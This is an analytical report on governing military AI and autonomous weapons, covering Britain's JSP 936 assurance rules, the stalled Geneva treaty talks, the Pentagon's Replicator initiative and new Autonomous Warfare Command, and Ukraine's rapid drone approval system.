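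When developers hand a system over to another organisation, the senior officer there must understand and accept the risk of using it. The US Army did not plan such a step when it moved the Shadow drone to aviation units that considered it a liability. A formal handover would at least have given those units a chance to object.

Staff rate the risk of each use of AI by how likely harm is and how bad it would be. "Critical" and "severe" risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. "Major" risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The Army can approve "moderate" and "minor" risks itself.

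Under the British rules, AI that helps to apply physical force gets special attention, but the decision goes to the highest level only if the risk is high enough. The American rule sends certain kinds of weapon to senior officials however small the risk. In principle, a British weapon that chooses its own targets could therefore be approved at a lower level than its American equivalent. A badly designed personnel program could also be referred to a minister if it posed enough risk.

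The rating has a weakness because staff base it on the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. Suppose a drone would pose a severe risk without safeguards, but a moderate one with a radio link that lets an operator call off an attack. The Army could approve the drone without going higher. If the enemy then jams the link, the risk is severe again, and no senior official has accepted it.

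Assessors can avoid this by treating jamming as a normal condition, and the directive recommends considering hostile environments. Much of the assessment depends on how honestly they account for safeguards that fail. Both the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado and the cruiser Gettysburg relied on identification equipment that wasn't working properly. The detailed method for rating risk belongs in a second part of JSP 936, which the ministry has not made public.

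### Evidence from first plan to daily use

The Ministry of Defence asks for evidence throughout a system's life.

| Stage | What the project has to do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Get legal advice, assess ethical risks and plan how to meet the ministry's principles |
| Requirements | Identify new hazards and define the conditions in which the AI will operate |
| Design | Divide tasks between people and machine so that people stay accountable |
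| Building | Keep separate data for training, testing and independent checks, and record where it came from |
| Testing | Show that the AI works across its intended conditions and behaves safely outside them |
| Handover | Have the new senior officer accept the risk |
| Use | Monitor the AI and its surroundings, and add expert checks on risky decisions |
| Modification | Test old behaviour as well as new |

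If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, troops must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This rule is useful, but it could take a weapon out of use in the middle of a campaign.

Meeting every item on this list could take a new project years. The ministry's cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the tools for complying with it did not exist yet. Teams that cannot fully comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply later. They can also tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. A British project can therefore proceed with a gap in its evidence, provided somebody has recorded the gap and accepted responsibility for it.

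Some of the missing guidance has since appeared. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook from the Defence AI Centre that explains how the ministry expects developers to design AI and gather evidence for it.

### Asgard's timetable

Asgard is a British Army network that connects sensors, commanders and weapons so that troops can find and strike targets faster. The Ministry of Defence showed it to the press in a mock headquarters in July 2025, eight months after issuing JSP 936. That month it also invited companies to develop software for the "Decide" part of targeting, and 26 of them won contracts, according to Drone Wars UK.

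By November 2026, a ground robot made by ARX Robotics had passed targets to Asgard during an exercise in Kenya. The company says this made the process of sensing, deciding and striking ten times faster (West, 2026, *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*).

A tenfold gain in speed is hard to achieve without changing the human's part in the process. Suppose a strike used to take 20 minutes, including two for an officer to check the target. A strike ten times faster would take two minutes in total. If the officer still took two minutes, everything else, including the missile's flight, would have to be instant. In practice the officer would have to check faster, check less or start checking while the machines were still working. The company's figure covers the whole process, so it doesn't show what happened to the time for human judgement, which JSP 936 is supposed to protect.

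The Army also faces a larger deadline, for the Digital Targeting Web, which is to link sensors and weapons across all the services. The government promised a first working version in 2026 and the full web in 2027. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the project as having strong foundations but gaps in its implementation.

Only one of RUSI's eight main recommendations is about the pace of assurance, the work of showing that a system can be trusted. That recommendation is for methods that allow frequent updates of secure software. Most of the others concern authority, money, skills, common technical standards and relations with industry. RUSI also wants exercises at realistic scale, which would take more time.

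No public evidence shows that JSP 936 slowed Asgard. The directive may have been easy to satisfy while people made the decisions in exercises, or the Army may have postponed some of the evidence, as the cover note allows. Outsiders can't tell which without Asgard's risk rating and the assessment behind it. A working connection in Kenya also doesn't show that the network is ready for a war in which an enemy feeds it false targets.

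### When allies share targets

NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI, which the alliance revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, quotes them in an article comparing allied standards. The responsibility principle requires a person to answer for the result but doesn't specify when that person has to act. An officer could meet it by approving each strike or by approving a drone's search area the night before.

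According to the article, the American, British and NATO standards rest on the same law of war and differ mainly in procedure, training and record-keeping. The article counts Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as part of that shared law, although the United States has never ratified the protocol and accepts only some of its rules as customary law. Still, the difference in procedure is what an officer on duty at night notices.

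The article imagines a night when an ally's software recommends a target to an Australian commander at 02:47, with a confidence score of 0.94. Analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours building the case. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, but has no written procedure for deciding.

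If three countries' lawyers each need 30 seconds, they use up the whole 90-second window by speaking in turn, but leave the commander a minute if they work at the same time. A coalition can only arrange this beforehand, by agreeing who checks what and rehearsing it. The Cove's proposals include having a second officer confirm certain AI-recommended strikes, and having lawyers ask whether national rules permit the attack, whatever standard the ally's tool follows. Both checks take much less time if the staff have practised them.

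The coalition could also pass the target to the ally with the loosest rules. That preserves speed, but the stricter country then controls only its own weapons. If the stricter country's sensors found the target, it may still have to explain its part in a strike that goes wrong.

National differences also affect what must be ready before fielding. Before British forces use foreign AI or data, the directive requires the relevant senior officer to be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its AI, the directive only recommends that the officer check, as far as possible, that the ally's use would comply.

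An ally may refuse to hand over its test results because they are secret or because a company owns them. British staff would then have to run their own tests, reject the tool, or tailor the rule and accept more risk. This is a bigger problem for Britain than for the United States, because Britain depends heavily on American technology. An agreement on standards for human control would not address another risk of that dependence. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports anxiety in Westminster about American "kill switches", which could let a supplier disable a system that British troops rely on.

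In August 2026, Britain also gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. The data could make British systems much better at recognising equipment in real conditions. But JSP 936 requires the ministry to document where training data came from and whether it was collected legally and ethically, and units under fire may not have kept good records. NATO is working on a certification standard for responsible AI, which could save allies from repeating one another's checks if they trust one another's certificates.

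### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could in principle replace some of these national differences with a common minimum standard. Countries have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement that already restricts mines and bans blinding lasers.

The draft text from the convention's expert group would limit the types of target an autonomous weapon may attack, how long it may operate and the area it may cover. The Plover's autonomous mode already has all three limits. The draft would also require training and human intervention. The intervention requirement is harder to meet and, like the Senate's bill, raises the question of whether limits set before launch are enough.

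The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules that go further. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and supervision by people who can intervene in time. It also suggests using them only where there are no civilians. Under that limit, the Plover could be used in an empty desert but not along a road used by civilian lorries.

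In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement supporting "meaningful human control", according to The Cove. Australia did not join them, and has co-sponsored papers at the talks with the United States and Britain. A treaty has wider support, with Stop Killer Robots counting 98 states in favour midway through the convention's review conference in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

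States that prefer national rules argue that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and that each military can adapt its procedures as technology changes. But a government can loosen its own rules just as quickly, which is also a drawback of Directive 3000.09. China supports a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons.

A treaty would be difficult to verify because inspectors could not learn much by looking at a drone. The same drone can wait for an operator's decision in one software mode and choose its own target in another. This is a reason to doubt that a treaty would restrain a government that wants to cheat. It is a weaker argument against a treaty among governments that mean to comply, because their lawyers, trainers and engineers would build the limits into their work.

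The convention's members decide by consensus, so broad support was not enough. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the membership at 128. If all 98 supporters are members, they make up about 77 per cent of the total.

According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's opening day and refused on the final night to accept the word "negotiate" in the report. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to Russian and American opposition.

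*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the expert group will recommend whether the text should be binding. A manager developing a weapon today therefore has no new treaty requirement to meet. Building in a timer and a geographic boundary would still be sensible, since American and British rules already favour such limits and any eventual agreement probably would too.

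### Whether stricter rules delay weapons

Some requirements for stricter control add work before a weapon is fielded, while others mostly restrict what troops can do with it afterwards. Opponents often object that stricter control would make troops wait longer for weapons, but this applies mainly to the first kind of requirement.

| Requirement | Before fielding | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Tests across all intended conditions | More testing | Little restriction |
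| Checks on an ally's AI | A wait for the ally's evidence, or more testing | Some tools unavailable |
| Training | More courses and practice | Little restriction |
| Limits on targets, duration and area | Often less testing | Some attacks ruled out |
| Ability to intervene throughout an attack | More engineering if the design lacks a reliable link | Attacks ruled out when the link fails |
| Human approval of each target | More staff to train | Slower attacks |

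Stricter rules don't always delay a weapon. In the hypothetical 20-month programme described earlier, they could add up to eight months of testing without extending the programme, because doctrine and training would still finish last.

Limits on use can bring a weapon into service sooner. Suppose testers need three weeks for each combination of terrain and light. Testing in desert, farmland and towns, by day and by night, would take 18 weeks, while testing only in desert by day would take three. If testing takes longer than the other preparations running alongside it, the army can field a restricted version up to 15 weeks earlier and add the other settings as results come in. The restriction would still delay the weapon for troops fighting in a town, who could not use it until it had been tested in towns.

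The evidence from real programmes is weaker than the arithmetic. Asgard moved fast under a directive that sounds strict, but the directive lets teams comply later, so this is a weak test of the claim. Comparing Britain with the United States wouldn't settle the question either, because the two countries differ in money, industry and much else.

How long a requirement takes to meet also depends on who is available to carry it out, and even a mild rule will cause delays if there are too few testers for the weapons being delivered. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record officials telling the panel that "Responsible AI is not free", because training, skills and technical checks need money. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that reforms have made British purchasing faster without addressing AI's particular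 difficulties, including the specialist judgement needed to tell whether a product works. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and Cole and Wilkinson want it to invest in mandatory testing as well.

*Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that the Royal Navy is expanding its use of uncrewed vessels while the Ministry of Defence and its maritime regulator are still working out how to classify and regulate them. Until they decide, builders can't be sure what evidence they will have to provide. Meeting a strict rule known from the start might take less time than meeting a lenient one introduced after the design is finished.

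## Replicator and the Autonomous Warfare Command

While the rules for autonomous weapons were changing, the Pentagon was changing who was responsible for getting them to the troops. In 2023 it set out to buy thousands of cheap drones through the existing military services before organising forces around them. By late 2026 it was building a new command that should organise the forces first, although the Pentagon asked Congress for most of the money before the command existed.

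### Thousands promised, hundreds delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched the Replicator initiative in August 2023. The Pentagon promised the troops several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, for use in the air, at sea and elsewhere. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in battle.

By the deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Many of the Ukrainian drones carry smaller warheads over shorter distances, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Even so, ten Switchblades cost about $1 million, which makes it hard to call them "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose in combat.

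Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause. The initiative had no budget line of its own, so its money came through the services, which made the Replicator team use their existing contracting arrangements instead of faster ones.

Hicks had chosen not to give Replicator a separate budget, to deliver weapons sooner without "new bureaucracy", and she had a point. The first annual budget she could have built around Replicator was for fiscal year 2025, which began when 13 of the programme's 24 months had passed. The armed forces spent that whole year on stopgap funding for the first time, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Stopgap funding usually rules out new programmes, so a separate budget might have given the team more freedom but no money.

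A committee of the services chose the aircraft, which left purchasing decisions to uniformed officers who may have lacked the technical knowledge to make them. After the committee chose the Switchblade, one programme office managed the aircraft and another managed the munition, even though a Switchblade is both.

Both officials belonged to the programme, so they had some reason to blame the services. An officer on the committee could reply that choosing a weapon already in production was sensible with only 24 months available.

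Steckler also blames America's weak industrial base for part of the shortfall. This is hard to separate from the bureaucratic causes. A manufacturer won't expand a factory for orders that may never come, so slow contracts can look like a shortage of factories. The technical problems are easier to separate, because jamming made the Switchblade less useful in Ukraine but doesn't explain why so few arrived.

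In June 2026, a Senate staffer gave another diagnosis, according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). The staffer said that Replicator had been buying drones, but the real issue was how to turn them into forces commanders could use. The military calls this force generation, which includes forming, training and equipping units.

A lack of trained units can't directly explain why Replicator delivered so few drones, although a service may not push hard for drones that no unit is waiting for. The lack of trained units would have mattered more if the drones had arrived. Suppose 3,000 had come on time and the Army had given 30 to each of 100 companies. At four trained operators per company, it would have needed 400. If its three-week course had 20 places and ran six times a year, it would have trained 120 operators a year, and the last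 company would have waited more than three years. The Army could have added instructors, but it would have had to order that well before the drones arrived.

### LUCAS, from contract to combat in under a year

The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) reached combat much faster. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for it in summer 2025. Less than a year later, the drone was flying in the war with Iran.

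SpektreWorks reverse-engineered the Iranian Shahed, a long-range attack drone that armies had already used in large numbers in Ukraine and the Middle East. The Pentagon bought the resulting drone through a fast-track purchasing programme that dated from 2022, without having to wait for a new command.

LUCAS probably also needed little new doctrine. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch. American staffs have planned cruise missile strikes in much the same way for decades, so they already had people to choose the targets and lawyers to check them.

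If crews used LUCAS like a basic Shahed, a person selected every target, so the drone was semi-autonomous and needed no senior review. Jamming the control link would have mattered less because the crew had no further decisions to send. But human control would have depended almost entirely on work done before launch, possibly hours before impact.

A version of LUCAS that picked its own targets would have needed senior review and more training. The rapid fielding of LUCAS therefore supports buying first only when the existing organisation already knows how to use the weapon.

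It also provides little evidence about buying in bulk. A $30 million contract pays for 3,000 drones only if each costs $10,000 or less, a tenth of the price of a Switchblade. Steckler thinks it is unclear how far SpektreWorks can expand. LUCAS is also a single case that people noticed because it succeeded, and similar contracts that failed would have attracted less attention.

### A successor with 240 times the budget

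The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in 2025 and turned it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* calls the group a "pathfinder" for bringing AI and unmanned systems to the troops. The group started with about $225 million. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much and more than the $52.8 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*.

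*The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) warned in May that nearly all of the new money depended on a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority, without a filibuster, but the majority still has to agree. By October, the start-up money for the Autonomous Warfare Command was also due to come from a reconciliation bill, and its passage was in doubt, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

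Replicator had little control over its money, which Congress had already approved. The DAWG would control a very large sum if Congress approved the funding.

Even a successful vote might not be enough. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that progress on drones, among other priorities, depends on steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. This seems especially true of the organisational work. The Pentagon can spend a one-time sum on drones within a year or two, but it has to pay instructors and mechanics every year, and few soldiers will commit their careers to a unit that may lose its funding.

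Hegseth's first plan for a permanent organisation, signalled in spring 2026, was a "sub-unified" command, which is a headquarters beneath one of the full combatant commands, like the one for American forces in Korea. At about the same time, the general in charge of American forces in Latin America ordered his own autonomous warfare command, according to U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The similar names have caused some confusion, but the Latin American command is a regional commander's way of using drones. It shows that regional commanders can organise drones without waiting for Washington.

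### The portfolio manager

On 29 June 2026, Hegseth created a single manager for the Pentagon's unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy defence secretary. He set out the job in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. Most of the manager's powers correspond to something that went wrong with Replicator.

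| Replicator's problem | What the manager can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Money flowed through the services | Direct changes to their drone budgets | The deputy secretary settles disputes |
| The team had to use existing contracting arrangements | Choose the contracting office and tell it to use faster methods | Someone still has to do the contracting work |
| A committee of the services managed selection | Decide which programmes go ahead | The service secretaries sit on a board that helps to direct the manager |
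| Two offices managed one weapon | Run one portfolio | Existing major programmes stay outside it |
| Industry was weak | Nominate programmes for priority in getting supplies | New factories take time |
| Few units were ready | Oversee tactics and reviews of doctrine, organisation and training | The manager cannot command forces |

The portfolio covers aerial drones of up to about 600 kilograms (such as LUCAS), ground robots, most unmanned vessels, counter-drone weapons, and the software for autonomy and swarming. The Air Force's uncrewed wingmen are too heavy to be included, so the manager can only coordinate with the Air Force on technical standards for them.

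A single office can still be slow. Steckler points to the F-35 fighter, which has had a joint office with authority across three services since 2001 and has still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. A small drone is much simpler than a fighter, so drone programmes will not necessarily have the same problems. The Pentagon also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025, although Hegseth exempted the manager's staff from hiring freezes and cuts.

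The manager decides when a drone is ready for mass production, oversees its operational tests and can halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. The power to halt is a useful safeguard, but in his memo Hegseth also tells the department that "speed of execution is paramount", which gives the manager an obvious reason not to use it. The Pentagon's independent testing office could provide a check, but its proposed budget for 2027 is two-thirds smaller, according to the Arms Control Association.

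The under secretary for policy keeps the lead on policy, but must coordinate all policy on unmanned systems with the manager. The official responsible for fielding drones quickly will therefore help to rewrite the rules that can delay them. This could make the rules more practical, since the manager will know where programmes get stuck, but it could also make them weaker.

### A four-star command by October 2027

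Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

In the U.S. military, the services recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them in operations. The new headquarters would be a combatant command with "service-like authorities", so it would do some of both. U.S. Special Operations Command already works this way. It trains commandos and buys their specialised equipment, while regional commanders usually direct the missions.

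According to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth said that Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, rather than for any one type of drone. He wants operators to work directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, and frontline units to have more say over spending. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems.

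Each service will set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the Army's leaders had already received a memo, dated 1 October, ordering them to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

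On 30 November, West and Strasiser sent senior Pentagon leaders a one-page list of deadlines, which Vincent obtained.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on powers to buy equipment and act like a service |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

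The career fields may be the most valuable item. Patriot crews lost their best people to routine rotation, and Shadow operators worked under warrant officers who might never have flown a drone. With a career field, a soldier can spend ten or fifteen years working with autonomous weapons and eventually lead a unit that uses them. But it will take years to develop the first experienced sergeants, even though the order to create a career field takes only days.

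The October 2027 date for initial operational capability is harder to interpret. A weapon reaches that milestone when a first unit can use and support it, but a headquarters could declare it once it has a commander, a staff and a few delegated powers, before any new drone unit is ready to fight.

Doctrine written on the usual schedule is unlikely to be ready by the command's target date. If work began on the day of Hegseth's speech and took the normal minimum of 15 months, it would finish at the end of December 2027, three months after that date. At the wartime pace of the 2006 counterinsurgency manual, it would finish at the end of July 2027. The command could issue provisional guidance in the meantime.

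The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and the Senate then has to confirm the officer. If confirmation took three months, the commander would have less than six months to get the headquarters ready.

Fiscal year 2027 ends on 30 September 2027, the day before the command's target date. If Congress provides the $54.6 billion early in that year, the Pentagon could sign many contracts before the command can say what its units need. That would repeat Replicator's order of events with far more money. If Congress doesn't provide it, the command could open with a general and new career fields but few new drones.

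### Which powers need a law

Hegseth can do a good deal without new legislation. He can order the services to create jobs and move staff, and he can delegate powers he already holds, as he did for the portfolio manager. The November memo says that if Congress passes no law, he "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. Existing law already lets the president establish combatant commands, so legislation is probably needed mainly for the "service-like" part. Congress passed a law giving Special Operations Command its own budget and its own power to buy equipment. Without a similar law, the Autonomous Warfare Command would depend on money that Congress gave to others, which the Pentagon can move only within limits.

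A later defence secretary could also withdraw delegated powers just by issuing another memo. That risk would matter to a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory, and to an officer deciding whether to leave a secure career in fighters or tanks.

### The Senate's robotics command

Hegseth's announcement came more than three months after senators proposed a similar command. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill, which also contained the human-control provisions, would allow a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star officer. The Arms Control Association reported that the committee wanted to mandate the command, but the committee itself described the section as "permitting the establishment" of one. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous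 Systems*.

The senators' command would form and train forces, write doctrine and ensure that the services' systems could work together. It would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy drones from online marketplaces. A Senate staffer said it would eventually hand the generation of unmanned forces back to the services, according to DefenseScoop. Under this plan, the command would concentrate scarce expertise while the field is young, and the services would take over once every brigade and ship knew how to use drones.

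A vote on taking up the bill in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Such votes normally need 60 in favour. Negotiators later worked from the committee's bill and the House-passed version, but the Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention the command when it announced the negotiated text on 8 December.

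### The case for one command

Roger Wicker, the committee's chairman, argues that the command would standardise how all the services use unmanned systems in combat. Until now each service has developed drones for its own missions, with its own systems and plans for using them. A drone swarm that defends a port might need Navy boats, Army ground robots and Air Force aircraft to share a network, and no single service has much reason to pay for the network.

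A four-star commander would also have the rank to argue with the service chiefs about money. Replicator's team lacked that rank, as did A.T. Ball, the colonel who couldn't persuade the Army to build on Task Force ODIN's success with drones in Iraq.

The best evidence for a separate organisation may be the Apache–Shadow experiment, in which helicopter units eventually left their drones at home. People whose careers depend on drones would probably have tried harder to make them work, or complained sooner that the Shadow wasn't good enough.

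### The case against

The most common objection is duplication. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, says the new headquarters would repeat functions that exist elsewhere, "including at the leadership level", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*. The Pentagon had considered cutting its combatant commands from 11 to 8. Hegseth promised to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 per cent in the same speech in which he announced a new four-star post, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026).

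Duplication is already a risk, and the new command could add to it. The portfolio manager has power over budgets, testing and standards, and a command with service-like authorities would seek the same powers. If both keep their powers after October 2027, a programme manager could need agreement from both, as well as from a service. Hegseth could avoid this by placing the portfolio manager under the new commander. That would put one person in charge of both buying and fighting, which is roughly what Hegseth says he wants.

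Critics also doubt that the command would ever hand its work back. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that entrenched interests would have a stake in keeping it. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute expects it to act as a "sales team" for robots. These predictions are speculative, but large headquarters tend to outlive the reasons for creating them, and the Senate staffer promised a handover only "sometime in the future."

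A central command's distance from the fighting is a more serious problem. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, points out that many robots will become part of an individual soldier's kit. A central command makes no more sense for those robots than for rifles. He would assign the weapons to the lowest levels of each service.

The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFA Opposes Proposed Robotic and Autonomous Command* (2026) makes a related argument about aircraft, that the military might gain more by developing unmanned ones alongside crewed ones. This is surely true for the Air Force's uncrewed wingmen, which must fly with fighters, but much less clear for a LUCAS, which flies alone. The association campaigns for the Air Force, which could lose aircraft and money, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

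The Apache–Shadow experiment also offers this side some support. Ball's task force in Iraq did well because one local commander could mix helicopters and drones to suit each mission. If the drones had belonged to a headquarters in another country, he would have had to ask for them.

A division of labour would meet most of these objections. A central command could write standards, train instructors and buy common software, while brigades and ships owned the drones they used every day. The command could keep only units that no single service would build, such as mixed swarms that operate across land, air and sea. But four-star headquarters rarely seek a narrower role, and the Senate's wording would give the command authority over "all functions relating to robotic and autonomous systems".

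### Who would decide to fire

The portfolio manager can buy a drone and stop its fielding, but can't send it into battle. Hegseth wrote in June that the manager's authority over people and organisations did not extend to the operational employment of forces.

The limits of the new command's role are much less clear. Its approved mission includes integrating the services and industry to build unmanned capabilities quickly, and to "deliver persistent combat power". The quoted phrase could mean supplying trained units to other commanders or directing attacks itself. The Senate's bill would have the command employ its systems "through other combatant commands". "Through" suggests that a regional commander would stay in charge of the battle, but the same sentence of the bill makes the robotics command responsible for conducting the function.

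David Deptula, a retired general at the Air & Space Forces Association's research institute, fears this would separate autonomous weapons from "the commanders responsible for the outcome of the fight". Defence contractors help fund his institute, and some build crewed aircraft that compete with drones for money. But his worry is reasonable, as an example shows.

Suppose the command sends a crew with 200 drones to support an Army division. The division's commander studies the test results and lets the drones search a valley for armoured vehicles. Overnight, the command's engineers notice that the enemy has changed its camouflage, so they load new recognition software. In the morning a drone attacks a tractor. The division's commander authorised the attack on the basis of tests of the old software, and the engineers who replaced that software did not choose where the drones would search.

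Software suppliers can already cause this problem. It would happen more often under Hegseth's plan, which links engineers with operators so that weapons can be changed quickly. Somebody would also have to judge whether an overnight change was big enough to need a new senior review.

The Pentagon could settle much of this in the orders that set up the command. The orders could give the regional commander, or a subordinate such as the division's commander, all authority over targets, areas and time limits. The new command would then have to report to that officer any software change that might affect these, and the drones would stay on the ground until the officer accepted it. The enemy's new camouflage would sometimes work for hours longer as a result, but the officer responsible for an attack would know which weapon was carrying it out.

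## How Ukraine and Russia field drones under jamming

In Ukraine, engineers change drone software between battles, sometimes while working near the front. A unit may receive a drone before anyone has tested it thoroughly, trained many pilots on it or written down how to fight with it, and the unit then does much of that work while using the drone in combat. Jamming is a large part of the reason, because when one side changes its jammers, the other has to change its drones. A design that spent two years in trials would probably be out of date by the end.

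Ukraine's rules for military AI also lagged behind its purchases. It began buying 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, while officials were still developing procedures for them, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The country had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. In March 2026 its defence ministry opened a centre to organise the military's use of AI, and units now strike targets with more than 70 systems that use AI or computer vision, according to the ministry's *Smart weapons*.

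### Approval in as little as two weeks

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine followed the usual order for acquiring weapons, completing trials before issuing them to troops. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* compares typical acquisition times before and after the invasion, drawing on interviews and the author's years as a government adviser.

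| Stage | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is needed | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Design and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Approval | 1 to 2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for drones |
| Contract | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 6 months |
| Manufacture and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to 1 year |

Ukraine can approve a drone in two weeks, but contract and delivery typically add at least four months, so a drone that the military buys centrally would take about four and a half months to reach a unit. Ukraine saved more time on design, mostly by turning from state-owned firms to private companies.

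Ukraine's old system was slow but not especially careful. Between 2014 and 2020 it met only 13 per cent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment, and in 2020 about a fifth of research projects had been running for 20 years or more with few results. Officials told CSIS that many of these projects were used for corruption. Ukraine could therefore cut years from the process without losing years of useful testing.

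Ukraine sped up drone approvals in several steps. Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, said that clearing one or two drones used to take up to two years, while a simpler procedure had already cleared seven (Egypt Independent's *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*). In October 2023, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, announced the first approvals under another procedure, which took days instead of months (Ukrainska Pravda's *Days instead of months* (2023)). In 2024, the government cut the official time limit for approvals from 20 days to 10, although some still took three months.

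### What Ukraine dropped and what it kept

Under the old procedure, a new weapon went through factory tests and state trials, and a high-level commission checked it against the original requirements. It then received a NATO stock number and permission for use. Now a new weapon needs only the last of these steps. The maker submits five documents covering the weapon's purpose, design, test results and other matters. For drones and jammers, a directorate of the General Staff runs the necessary tests and issues the approval.

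Testing continues, but it now checks only whether a weapon matches the maker's own documents, which is easier than checking whether it suits the war. A reform of 2 March 2026 also ended the requirement that the state first confirm an urgent need for a product, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua adds that makers now approve their own specifications, and that the military can buy drones and small jammers with only the maker's quality certificate. A company can therefore write the standard for its own drone and certify that the drone meets it.

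Units now provide the main check, because they can buy from other suppliers. Commanders may buy drones without asking the General Staff, according to *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In December 2024 the government also began sending money for drones directly to units, setting aside $650 million for the next 11 months.

Units can test new drones in the field because the drones are cheap. If a unit tries 20 drones of a new model at $500 each and all of them fail, it loses $10,000 and perhaps a week. A formal trial might have cost more. An air force could not afford to lose 20 new fighter jets in a test.

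However, this sum includes only the buyer's losses, not the harm to any farmer whose van the drone's software mistakes for an army lorry. One Ukrainian targeting module, ZIR, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. That makes sense when soldiers also drive civilian vehicles, but someone still has to work out who is inside. The argument for quick approval is therefore much stronger for motors and batteries than for software that selects targets.

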